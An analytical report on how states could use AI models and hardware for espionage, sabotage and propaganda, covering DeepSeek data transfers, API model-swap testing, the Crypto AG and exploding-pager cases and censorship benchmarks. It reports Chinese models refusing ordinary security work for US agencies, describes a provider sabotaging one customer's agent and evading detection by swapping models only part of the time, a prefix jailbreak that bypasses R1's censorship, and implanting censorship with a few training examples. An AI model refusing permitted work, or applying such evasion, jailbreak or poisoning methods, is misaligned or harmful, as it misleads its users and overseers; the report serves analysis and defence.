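The provider of a hosted model avoids most of the problems of aiming an implant. It can choose its target after the target has signed up, adjust the sabotage as it learns more, and stop at any time. If the customer uses an agent, the model's output includes commands for the agent to run. The provider could send a command like the upload that Cohere recorded to one customer's agent on a single afternoon, and no other customer would receive it.

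Afterwards the victim has no weights to examine. It may have saved the harmful answer, which is evidence of what the provider delivered, but it can't run the same model again to find out why it gave that answer. The provider could restore the normal model and blame the answer on chance, since language models can give different answers to the same question.

A crude change to a hosted chatbot is easy to catch when its effects are public. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on X. Users noticed within hours, and xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt.

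The other accident, in August 2025, was subtler. A fault at Anthropic sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, which gave worse answers. The fault affected 0.8 percent of requests at first and 16 percent in the worst hour. Some users were affected much more than others, because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Users complained, but Anthropic took weeks to identify the cause, even though it had full access to its own systems and wanted to find it. A customer who suspected deliberate tampering would have far less information to work with.

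No provider is publicly known to have secretly given a chosen user altered answers on behalf of an intelligence service. CrowdStrike, Booz Allen and Hirundo changed the customer named in the prompt, so they did not test whether a provider treats particular accounts differently. The lack of known cases is weaker evidence against such tampering than against sabotage in open weights, because only the target would have received the altered answers.

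### What DeepSeek collected

Data collection is much better documented. In April 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator published detailed findings on the DeepSeek app's first month in the country. Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies was Volcano, a cloud provider affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. It received what users had typed into the chatbot and information about their devices, networks and apps.

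DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience. The regulator replied that this did not require users' prompts, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April. The regulator estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million users, which matches 50,000 daily users multiplied by 30 days. That calculation counts people again for each day they used the app, so the true number is probably much lower.

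The widely repeated concern that DeepSeek collected the rhythm of users' typing turned out to be mistaken. Its privacy policy had listed this data, but according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), the company told the regulator that it had never collected it anywhere and had added the clause while still designing the service. The regulator's head of investigations also noted that ChatGPT and similar services transfer data abroad too, but he objected that DeepSeek had done so without telling its users or asking their permission.

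DeepSeek accepted some of the regulator's recommendations, issued a Korean privacy policy and resumed downloads on 28 April, as The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* reports.

European regulators reached similar conclusions about where the data went. Italy's regulator imposed a ban on 30 January 2025, after DeepSeek gave answers the regulator considered inadequate and argued that EU law did not apply to the company. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026) lists investigations in a dozen other European countries. In Germany, the service was sending personal data to Chinese processors and storing it on servers in China, according to heise online's *Berlin data protection authority wants DeepSeek to be blocked in app stores*. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, said DeepSeek had not shown that the data was as well protected in China as in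 the EU.

The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May to remove its apps from German app stores, stop the transfers or make them lawful. When the company did none of these, the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content on 27 June.

Lawyers dispute whether DeepSeek broke the rule that Berlin cited. *DeepSeek and the China data question*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, questions whether "transfer" is the right term. Under EU regulators' guidance, a transfer requires one organisation to pass data to another in a third country, and a user who types directly into a Chinese company's app is not such an organisation. The law professor Theodore Christakis also considers Berlin's claim weak, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The dispute matters for the legal case but not for intelligence collection, because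 the text reaches a server in China either way.

Anyone who breaks into a hosted chatbot's server can also collect its users' data. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet with no password. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it, but another intelligence service could have copied the contents first.

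### From a server in China to an intelligence service

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask organisations and citizens for that help. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations.

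Scholars and lawyers disagree about how far China's 2017 National Intelligence Law reaches. Murray Scot Tanner, writing in Lawfare in 2017, argued that it created broad new duties to help with intelligence work, including offensive work, and left their limits vague. In a 2018 declaration for the telecoms company Huawei, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Zhong Lun told the US communications regulator that Chinese law did not authorise the state to make Huawei plant backdoors or spyware in its equipment. Donald Clarke of George Washington University replied that such readings are of little use if a company has no realistic way to refuse an unlawful demand.

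In *What China's National Intelligence Law Says, and Why It Doesn't Matter* (2024), Jeremy Daum of Yale's Paul Tsai China Center thinks critics read too much into Article 7, and that the article is not the main source of the danger, because officials can pressure companies with or without it. This view seems the most useful for judging DeepSeek, because even a narrow reading of Article 7 would not protect data on Chinese servers. Article 35 of the 2021 Data Security Law separately requires organisations to cooperate when police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation.

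A company that wanted to do as little as possible for the state could also hand over data far more easily than it could hide sabotage in a model. One engineer could export a customer's chats with a database query, whereas sabotage involves training runs, tests and more people who might reveal it.

None of this proves that an intelligence service has used DeepSeek's data. The Korean and German findings show where the data went and which rules the regulators thought DeepSeek had broken. They do not identify an intelligence officer who asked for the data or an operation that relied on it. CNAS describes an opportunity when it writes that Chinese AI systems create espionage vulnerabilities that China's security services are "uniquely positioned to exploit".

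In April 2025 a US House committee claimed that DeepSeek's app channels American users' information directly to the Chinese Communist Party through infrastructure connected to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, according to Radio Free Asia. The public evidence is weaker than that wording suggests. In February 2025 the security company Feroot told the Associated Press that it had found hidden code in DeepSeek's web login page that could send information to China Mobile. Feroot did not see the code send any data during tests in North America, but it could not rule out transfers for other users. Even a confirmed transfer to China Mobile would not show whether an intelligence agency had read the data.

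Regulators rarely produce proof that a state is collecting intelligence through hosted services. The best-documented case, the American PRISM programme, became public through documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. They described how the NSA obtained users' data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies under secret legal orders. Outsiders could have examined the companies' apps for years without finding the programme, because the data was handed over from the companies' own systems. If China had a similar arrangement with DeepSeek, the public record might look much as it does now.

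### The American removal order

In an order dated 24 July 2026 and published on 20 October, the US Department of Homeland Security told federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the department's reasons, which mostly concern data collection. Prompts typed into DeepSeek's applications might transfer sensitive data to China, where it could yield intelligence about Americans or government work. The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations".

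The DeepSeek order should be clearer about whether it covers weights that an agency runs on its own computers. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written audit of the text, finds that the order never uses the word "weights" and never defines "implementations". But the order does cover DeepSeek's products in general, with no exception for those that run offline. It also warns that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", a danger that would remain on a disconnected computer. An agency that kept a downloaded copy of DeepSeek V4 would probably be in breach unless it obtained an exception.

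Derivative models are harder to classify. An American company's product that runs DeepSeek's weights seems to fall under the clause on third parties. A version of Meta's Llama trained on DeepSeek's answers contains none of DeepSeek's weights, so it is unclear whether it counts as a "DeepSeek implementation". Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, points out that agencies will also struggle to find third-party implementations.

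The order exempts national security systems. A December 2025 law already restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, according to TechCrunch reporting that Bot Mutiny cites. Private companies and individuals can still use the app.

The order is weak evidence about sabotage. Its sentence on malware cites only research on DeepSeek's iPhone app, according to The Stochastic Parrot. Flaws in an app reveal little about whether anyone hid an implant in the weights. The order is better evidence that American officials consider data flowing to China the more pressing danger.

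### Checking which model an API runs

Customers can test whether a provider has swapped its model, even though they cannot see the weights. The usual method is to collect many answers from the API and many from a trusted reference, then ask whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same model. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared the two sets with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy:

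MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference, y and y′ are two from the API, and k measures how similar two answers are. The version of k that worked best counted the positions where both answers had the same character. If the models are the same, an answer from the API resembles one from the reference as much as two reference answers resemble each other, so the result should be close to zero. A result too large to be chance means the API differs from the reference in some way.

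With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test detected altered models a median of 77.4 percent of the time across the alterations the researchers tried, which included compression and further training. They then tested 31 commercial services that claimed to run Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. At the usual false alarm rate of 5 percent, chance would explain only one or two of these. The test can't show why the answers differed, but the most likely causes are innocent, such as compressing a model to save money.

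A provider can evade the test by swapping the model only some of the time. If a share q of the answers comes from the substitute, the expected value of MMD² falls to q² times its value under full substitution. At 10 percent, it is one-hundredth as large, so the tester needs roughly 100 times as many answers. At 1 percent, the tester needs about 10,000 times as many, which would turn ten answers per prompt into 100,000. Will Cai and colleagues similarly found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based on text alone had difficulty detecting compressed models and random mixtures of two models.

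Some APIs also report log probabilities, which measure the probability the model assigned to each token and reveal far more than the text does. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Timothée Chauvin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requests one token at a time and can detect a change as small as a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. But many providers do not report log probabilities, and a dishonest provider could calculate them with the original model while taking its answers from another.

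Outside testers cannot detect sabotage aimed at one account. If DeepSeek altered its answers only for the shipping company, a researcher with a different account would get the normal model no matter how many samples they took. The shipping company could test for this itself by sending the same prompts from a second account with no visible link to the company. But the provider might alter only answers about port software, so the test would have to include questions on that subject.

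Publishing the weights makes a provider's own service easier to check. Anyone can run DeepSeek's published model and compare it with what the company's API returns, whereas nobody outside OpenAI has a reference copy of GPT-6.2 Astra. A mismatch might still come from a filter or a hidden system prompt rather than different weights. Cai and colleagues suggest a more reliable check based on trusted execution environments, secure areas of a chip that can produce signed evidence of which software and weights they have loaded. But the provider has to install these and agree to the inspection, and a provider working for a spy service would be unlikely to volunteer.

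### Network logs, bans and domestic hosts

When a company uses a hosted service such as DeepSeek's, encryption hides the prompts from anyone watching the network, but the company's logs can still show which of its computers contacted the service, when, and how much they sent. After a scandal, the company could use those logs to estimate how much data it had lost. An implant in a model that the company runs itself may leave no such records.

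The company's network logs don't capture all of this use, however. An employee who pastes a contract into the app on a personal phone doesn't use the company's network. A software product that uses DeepSeek's API may send text only to its maker, which then passes it on to DeepSeek. The logs would then show only an ordinary connection to a familiar supplier.

Organisations with the most to lose can block the service. Australia blocked it on all government systems in February 2025, after its intelligence agencies judged the risk unacceptable, according to The Japan Times (2025). Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* describes a similar ban. Hosting therefore gives a spy service excellent control over targets that are careless or not especially sensitive, but little access to a well-run ministry.

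Many customers use a Chinese model through a provider in their own country. Microsoft began offering DeepSeek-R1 on its Azure cloud in January 2025. That May, its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate hearing that Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app because of the risk that data would go to China and that propaganda would influence the answers. The two policies are consistent on data, since DeepSeek does not receive what Azure's customers type. DeepSeek also cannot change the model overnight or single out one of those customers.

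The domestic provider takes over both of those powers and receives the prompts, so the customer has to trust that provider and its government instead. If the provider runs the published weights unaltered, it also runs anything hidden in them, and may expose thousands of customers who would never have downloaded a Chinese model themselves. But a large cloud company is better placed than most of its customers to scan the weights and archive them. It can also restrict what its customers' agents may connect to.

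## Hardware implants and intercepted shipments

A ministry that blocks Chinese chatbots and runs its models on its own servers still has to buy the servers. An intelligence service can use that purchase to supply an altered device. It can intercept a genuine product on its way to the buyer, sell altered goods through a front company, or secretly control a manufacturer. Each method has at least one well-documented case. American, Israeli and West German services ran these operations. The Israeli operation was sabotage, while the other two operations collected intelligence.

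### Interdiction of network equipment

Interdiction means intercepting goods on their way to a target and altering them. An NSA manager described the procedure in *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article in an internal newsletter. When a target ordered servers or routers, the agency and its partners diverted the shipment to a secret location. Staff opened the boxes, installed a beacon (an implant that contacts the NSA over the internet), repacked everything and sent it on.

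The manager ranked these operations among the unit's most productive because they placed access points inside well-defended networks in advance. In one case a beacon made contact only after several months, and the NSA then used it to explore the network. Interdiction of this kind is a way to begin an intrusion, and it gives the service the same control afterwards as other intrusions do. But the beacon's messages could reveal the implant.

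The public learned of the procedure in May 2014, when the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the newsletter article in a book based on Edward Snowden's documents. The article came with a photograph of NSA staff working on what Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identifies as a Cisco router. The newsletter article does not give the number of devices, the cost, the length of the programme or the share of beacons that made contact. It describes one success, chosen for a staff newsletter, so it is little evidence of how often the method worked.

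Intercepting a shipment depends on knowing which box is going to the target. In 2015 Cisco's security chief said the company had begun shipping equipment for some sensitive customers to addresses not linked to them. A customer can also collect equipment in person or buy it off the shelf.

### The exploding pagers

Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, sold Hezbollah devices it had built. Two retired officers who helped lead the operation described it on American television in December 2024. According to CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*, the agency started with walkie-talkies more than a decade before it used them. It hid explosives in the batteries, and Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 walkie-talkies through shell companies.

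Fighters carried the walkie-talkies in vests they wore in battle, so in 2022 Mossad began work on a pager that people would carry all the time. Hezbollah was already buying pagers from Gold Apollo, a Taiwanese company. Mossad used shell companies, including one in Hungary, to license the brand, and hired the saleswoman who usually dealt with Hezbollah. Neither she nor Gold Apollo knew that Mossad was involved. The explosives made the pager so bulky that Mossad's director doubted anyone would buy it, and the agency ran fake online advertisements praising its long battery life.

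The advertisements attracted other customers, whom Mossad put off by quoting high prices. The Hungarian company made ordinary pagers for ordinary clients but produced Hezbollah's separately, according to New York Times reporting summarised by Dawn. A publisher of open weights cannot separate its targets from other users this way.

By September 2024 Hezbollah members were carrying about 5,000 of the pagers. Mossad saw hints that the organisation was becoming suspicious, so it set off the pagers on 17 September and the walkie-talkies a day later. Superville (2024) reports in *Former agents explain how Israel got its exploding pager plan to work* that the pagers exploded even if nobody pressed a button to read the message. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the weapon's persistence had suddenly fallen, so it made sense to use it at once.

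CBS News reports that the two attacks killed about 30 people, including two children, and injured around 3,000. L'Orient Today's *How rigged devices and front companies sparked deadly explosions in Lebanon* (2024) reports more than 40 dead. Mossad had tested the charge on dummies to avoid hurting bystanders, but choosing the buyer did not ensure that only its fighters would be harmed.

The explosions ended the secrecy, and reporters linked the Hungarian company to Israel within about a day. One of the retired officers acknowledged that Mossad could not use the pagers again.

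### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made machines for encrypting governments' diplomatic and military messages. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it for about $7 million, according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*. The CIA bought out the Germans in 1994 and owned the company until about 2018, according to The Black Vault. Dover and Aldrich write in *Cryptography and the Global South* that more than 120 countries bought the machines.

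The NSA designed the machines' encryption to look strong, but the agency could break it with enough computing power. Some customers received these "readable" versions, while others received secure ones. American and German services intercepted the customers' messages and decrypted them, so the machines did not need to transmit anything to them.

By 1977 the NSA was reading about 57 percent of the encrypted messages it intercepted, compared with an estimated 29 percent or less without Crypto AG. In 1988 it decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 percent of Iran's total. Crypto Museum drew on internal CIA and BND histories, which Dover and Aldrich warn are self-congratulatory. But they also note that the two agencies wrote them partly in disagreement with each other, which makes the points the histories share more convincing.

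Crypto AG is the closest precedent for what people fear about Chinese AI developers, because a state secretly controlled a popular supplier and sold a weakened product around the world. But such a company is hard to run. Most of the staff did not know who owned Crypto AG, and the engineers kept repairing the weaknesses. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, gave Syria a secure version of a rigged voice encryptor, and the NSA could no longer read the Syrian traffic. He later said he had known about the operation all along. Another engineer, Mengia Caflisch, designed a machine the NSA could not break, and the company built 50 of them before the agency could intervene. Researchers at an AI company who didn't know about an implant might remove it by accident when they cleaned the training data or retrained the model.

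Customers also found weaknesses, including one that Italy and Egypt had spotted by 1976 and another that Argentina found in 1979. The company could send each of them a replacement that seemed stronger but that the NSA could still break. For one model, an engineer soldered three new chips onto the circuit board to replace an algorithm that had been meant to last 20 years and had survived about two. The operation lasted for decades because the owners could keep repairing their sabotage, which the publisher of a weights file cannot do once people have downloaded it.

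The secret came out gradually. Books published in 1977 and 1982 contained strong hints. In 1992 Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, who accused it of selling rigged machines after he was released. The Baltimore Sun described the NSA's role in detail in 1995, and American, German and Swiss journalists published the full story from the internal histories in February 2020. The CIA had kept the company for more than 20 years after the Baltimore Sun's article, so partial exposure did far less damage than one would expect from the tradecraft argument. Crypto AG could deny everything because its accusers had no machine they could use to prove the charge publicly.

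Other states also learned of the weakness or benefited from it. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service found out in 1993 and set out to break the machines' encryption itself. During the Falklands War, the Dutch navy helped Britain read Argentina's messages. Dover and Aldrich list the Soviet Union among those who eventually benefited.

### Why outsiders struggle to study a device

Swiss officials had an excellent lead that Crypto AG was sabotaging its machines, but they could not confirm it by examining one. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by a Swiss parliamentary committee, a former head of research at the company told the federal police in 1977 that German and American intelligence owned it and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. In 1979 the army's signals office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad. It took until 1982 to get one from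 a neighbouring country. A year later the office reported that the circuits did not match the user documentation, but that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

The investigators needed a machine from an affected customer, since those sold in Switzerland could be secure. That customer had to be willing to reveal how it protected its secrets. After 1976 Crypto AG gave each buyer of one model its own version of the encryption, so finding no sabotage in one country's machine would not have shown that another country's was secure. Taking a device apart can also damage it, and a second laboratory cannot check the result unless somebody lends it the device. With open weights, any laboratory can download the same file the victim used without permission from anyone.

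Once somebody opens the right device, though, the evidence can be much clearer than it is in model weights. Explosives in a battery have no innocent explanation, while nobody can recognise an implant by looking at billions of weights. Hardware implants escape detection mainly because few people can examine the devices. Many people can examine openly released weights, but they don't know what to look for.

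Even buyers who can inspect their equipment may miss a weakness. The Swiss committee believes that Crypto AG never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, partly because they could check the designs. But another Swiss manufacturer sold insecure machines to the federal government, and officials discovered this only between 2002 and 2008, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020). Swiss television later named the company as Omnisec.

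### Supermicro and Huawei

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese military operatives had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for the American company Supermicro. The article cited 17 anonymous sources and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report in unusual detail, and American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. A firm that Supermicro hired to test its boards found no malicious hardware. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security expert quoted in the article, later said its account closely matched hypothetical attacks he had described to the reporter.

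Bloomberg stood by the article and published a follow-up in 2021, but nobody has publicly produced an altered board, and the story remains unproven. The article cited seventeen sources, but readers could not tell how many had seen a chip and how many had only heard about one. Outsiders could not check the claim because they did not know which boards to examine. Cohere's accusation against Qwen was much easier to test because Check Point could download the same model.

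Huawei has been under suspicion for even longer. Sharma wrote in September 2026 that there was still "no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor exploited for state espionage". There have been unconfirmed reports, such as a 2021 Bloomberg story citing former officials who said that Australia had found malicious code in a Huawei software update in 2012. Huawei denied this.

Britain examined Huawei's products more closely than most countries did. From 2010 the work was done by a centre that Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious security flaws, which the officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. The centre also struggled to confirm that the source code it inspected matched the software running in British networks. People who download open weights can make the equivalent check in minutes by comparing hashes.

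Huawei's record is some evidence against the worst fears about the company, but Crypto AG shows that a supplier can be compromised for a long time without public confirmation. The CIA and BND had already owned Crypto AG for 13 years when the Swiss signals office reached its inconclusive result in 1983.

### Hardware and poisoned weights compared

| | Intercepted shipment | Front company | Controlled manufacturer | Poisoned open weights |
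|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of victims | One shipment at a time | One buyer at a time | A different version for each customer | Only through the trigger |
| Copies outsiders can inspect | Almost none | Almost none | Few, and they may differ | Unlimited identical copies |
| Cost | Staff and logistics for every shipment | Years of work and a false business | A company, which may earn a profit | Little beyond training the model |
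| Physical access | To each device | During manufacture | During manufacture | None |
| Lifespan | Until the owner replaces the device | Ten years for the walkie-talkies | Decades, with new versions | Until the target changes models |
| Certainty of effect | Fairly high if the device can make contact | High if people carry the device | Depends on intercepting messages | Depends on adoption, later training and the trigger |

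The costs of these operations are less predictable than they seem. Crypto AG had a cash reserve of roughly $20 million by about 1980, and the BND spent much of its share on other operations. A front company or an intercepted shipment brings in much less money, if any, and ties up skilled people. A state can poison a model cheaply only if it already controls a successful developer.

Hardware usually stays in use longer than a model because it is expensive to replace. The American programme to remove Chinese equipment from rural telephone networks began with $1.9 billion, but the approved costs grew to $4.98 billion. Sharma writes that the work was unfinished after six years. An organisation can replace a suspect model much faster, although it may have to adapt the software built around it.

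For a few known targets, hardware is clearly better. If altering and delivering a device costs $100,000 and works half the time, each success costs $200,000 on average. If poisoning a popular model costs $10 million and has a 6 percent chance of success against each target, as in the earlier example, each expected success costs nearly $17 million when there are ten targets. The two methods cost the same at about 830 targets, and the model is cheaper beyond that. These prices are invented and leave out the harm from exposure, but hardware, like intrusion, scales badly because the service has to pay again for every target.

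Each extra device also raises the chance of discovery. If somebody has a 0.1 percent chance each year of opening a given device and finding the implant, the chance that at least one implant is found within a year is about 1 percent for ten devices and more than 99 percent for 5,000.

Mossad's walkie-talkies suggest that the risk of discovery can be far lower. If 16,000 of them spent an average of five years in Hezbollah's hands without anyone finding the explosives, the yearly risk per device was probably below about one in 27,000. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had also put some of the rigged pagers through airport scanners without setting off an alarm. But the operation is a famous success. If Hezbollah had found the explosives in the second year, Mossad would have lost the whole stock, and we would have learned much less from the failure about how long such devices can stay hidden.

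Unlike Mossad, a Chinese intelligence service would not need to set up a front company, because factories in China already make much of the world's electronics. But a factory worker who adds a chip to a circuit board may not know which customer will receive it. If the service alters every board, it has much the same difficulty targeting particular users as the publisher of a poisoned model, and it also has to pay for the chips. To alter only the right boards, it needs access to the customer's order or help from someone who handles the shipment.

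## Open political alignment as a form of influence

A state that wants to shape opinion can use open weights without targeting a particular buyer, because each additional user adds to the potential audience for propaganda. Fortune (2026) reports that by August 2026 Alibaba had released more than 460 open Qwen models and counted over 300,000 derivatives of them. By contrast, open weights are poorly suited to sabotaging a particular ministry, because everyone receives the same file and most users would be bystanders.

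Influence can also work at a very low success rate. In an invented example, ten million people a year each ask a Chinese model one political question about China, 20 percent of them get an answer that takes the official line, and 1 percent of those change their minds. That would be 20,000 people a year. An intelligence service trying to disable one system on one day would need a much higher success rate.

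Most of the other drawbacks in the tradecraft argument also don't apply here. Ideological alignment, which means training a model to follow a state's political line, is public policy in China, so exposure would not reveal a secret method. Chinese users also get the political line, often in a stronger form than foreigners do, which is what their government wants.

### From "Core Socialist Values" to the weights

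China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses these services to uphold the Core Socialist Values, twelve ideals from the Communist Party's 2012 congress that include prosperity, democracy and patriotism. More specific prohibitions follow, including one on generating content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

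If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, describes the tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, the developer writes at least 2,000 test questions and tries at least 1,000 of them on the model, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions in one set and no more than 5 percent in another, which includes questions about China's political system, image and history. A developer therefore can't pass by refusing every question about China, which gives it a reason to train the model to give approved answers.

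China Media Project (2025) asked Qwen a question based on test prompts that China's internet regulator appears to endorse: "Is negative international public opinion about China a national security risk?" Qwen could refuse to answer, but an answer defending the government's view would serve the state better.

Booz Allen overstates the law when it says all Chinese AI models must reflect these values. Article 2 exempts research and applications that do not serve the public in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no provision specifically on publishing weights. A developer could in principle release unaligned weights abroad and rely on filters at home. But most leading developers also serve the Chinese public, and making a second version would cost money and might annoy officials. They presumably find it easier to publish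 the model they already prepared for the domestic market.

### Censorship that persists offline

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) showed in *R1dacted* that DeepSeek-R1's censorship is in the downloadable weights as well as the online chatbot. They collected 10,030 English prompts on subjects that Chinese censors suppress. They kept a prompt only if R1 censored it and none of three American models treated it as harmful, so R1's 100 percent censorship rate on this set results from how they selected the prompts.

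In a second, more informative test, the researchers generated 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and the lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward. When they translated the original prompts, R1 censored 99.6 percent of them in Chinese, 81.3 percent in Korean and 61.2 percent in Farsi.

R1 rarely refused outright. In 97.3 percent of the censored English answers, it skipped its usual written reasoning and gave a stock statement praising China or its policies. The researchers could easily bypass this behavior by starting the model's reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", repeating the phrase if necessary. R1 then gave a full answer to 97.9 percent of the prompts.

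DeepSeek had also trained six smaller models on about 800,000 of R1's answers. These censored no more than 0.3 percent of the same prompts, probably because few of the training examples were political. So a publisher can't count on either its political line or an implant reaching every derivative. But passing the line on takes little effort. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples, and a small Qwen model trained on them then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its scores in maths and science hardly changed.

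### What the censorship benchmarks count

The US government's tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The rates themselves may still be low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives the rates for DeepSeek V3.1 on one dataset as 5 percent of English answers and 12 percent of Chinese ones. CAISI also has a stake in the result, since the announcement quotes the Commerce Secretary celebrating that "American AI dominates".

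Later tests produced much higher figures. Luria reports Hirundo's October 2026 finding that a Qwen3.6 model gave censored or party-aligned answers to 89.8 percent of the questions on Hirundo's own benchmark. Interpretic AI and Nous Research, two companies that publish modified models, tested Qwen3.8-27B. The table compares these results with CAISI's test of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*.

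| Tester | Model | Questions | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirundo | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 on sensitive topics | Censored or party-aligned answers | 89.8% |
| Hirundo | Qwen3-Coder | The same 500 | Censorship, bias or propaganda | 46.6% |
| Interpretic AI | Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive ones, in Chinese | Censored answers | 86.7% |
| Nous Research | Qwen3.8-27B | 803 across seven subjects | Answers that adopt the state's account | 22% |
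| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI's set, in Chinese | Party talking points the model agrees with | about 26% |
| CAISI | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI's set, in English | Party talking points the model agrees with | 7% |

Interpretic AI and Nous Research tested the same model and got results of 87 and 22 percent, respectively. Interpretic AI asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, while Nous Research drew its prompts from English-language sources and included subjects such as education and the environment. They also counted answers differently. Nous Research counted an answer only if its judge, another AI model, could quote a phrase adopting the official line, so plain refusals didn't count. A headline figure like 89.8 percent therefore doesn't show what share of all a model's answers, or even of all its answers about China, are biased.

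Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) is the most useful of these tests because it compares Chinese and Western models. Five Western models adopted the Chinese state's account in 0.3 to 0.6 percent of answers, compared with 15 percent for Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and 16 percent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The judge did not know which model had written each answer. Nous Research has an interest in finding bias that its own model removes, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come from the scoring alone.

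The lean also varies with the setting. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a study from the testing company Vals AI, found that Chinese models gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English, and generally fewer when told they were working in the United States. Running them as coding agents typically reduced the lean too. When Ozerov asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, its answer began with "Yes".

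American models show a weaker version of the same pattern, so a state can spread its line without publishing any weights or getting a developer's cooperation. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Multi-part case study on China's media'*, describes a study in Nature that found Chinese state media in a public dataset used to train AI models. After the researchers trained Meta's Llama 2 further on 6,400 state-scripted news items, its answers were more favourable to Beijing than the original model's nearly 80 percent of the time. GPT-4o's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese than in English 84 percent of the time.

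### Booz Allen's refusal rates

Booz Allen tested whether models would do work that Beijing would oppose. The researchers posed as American agencies and asked for things like a tool to detect Volt Typhoon and a secure messaging app for the Uyghur diaspora. On average, the five models refused 80, 54, 32, 8 and 2 percent of requests. The lowest rate is presumably Claude's, which would put the four Chinese models between 8 and 80 percent.

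Booz Allen's technical appendix contradicts this. The researchers paired tasks about China with matching tasks about Russia. According to the appendix, the Chinese companies' models did the Russian tasks but turned down the matching Chinese ones "in all cases". That would mean all four Chinese models refused 100 percent of the China versions.

Averaging over both countries doesn't resolve the conflict. The appendix lists 11 prompts about China and 9 about Russia, so a model that refused all the China prompts and none of the Russia prompts would have a refusal rate of 55 percent. One published rate is close to that, but 80 percent is too high and 8 percent is far too low. The most charitable interpretation is that each model refused every China prompt at least once. Each test was run up to 15 times, and one refusal in 15 is about 7 percent, so even the model at 8 percent could have done this.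 The appendix does not say that Booz Allen counted refusals this way.

The appendix contains other errors. Two of the China prompts have no Russian counterpart, and Booz Allen reports the pattern for "all five vendors" although only four are Chinese. According to the appendix, the same prompt can also produce a refusal on one attempt and code on the next. This fits the averages much better than a claim about all cases, so the averages are the figures to use. The Russian versions are a good control, but Booz Allen doesn't publish their refusal rates, so readers can't calculate how much of the 80 percent is specific to China.

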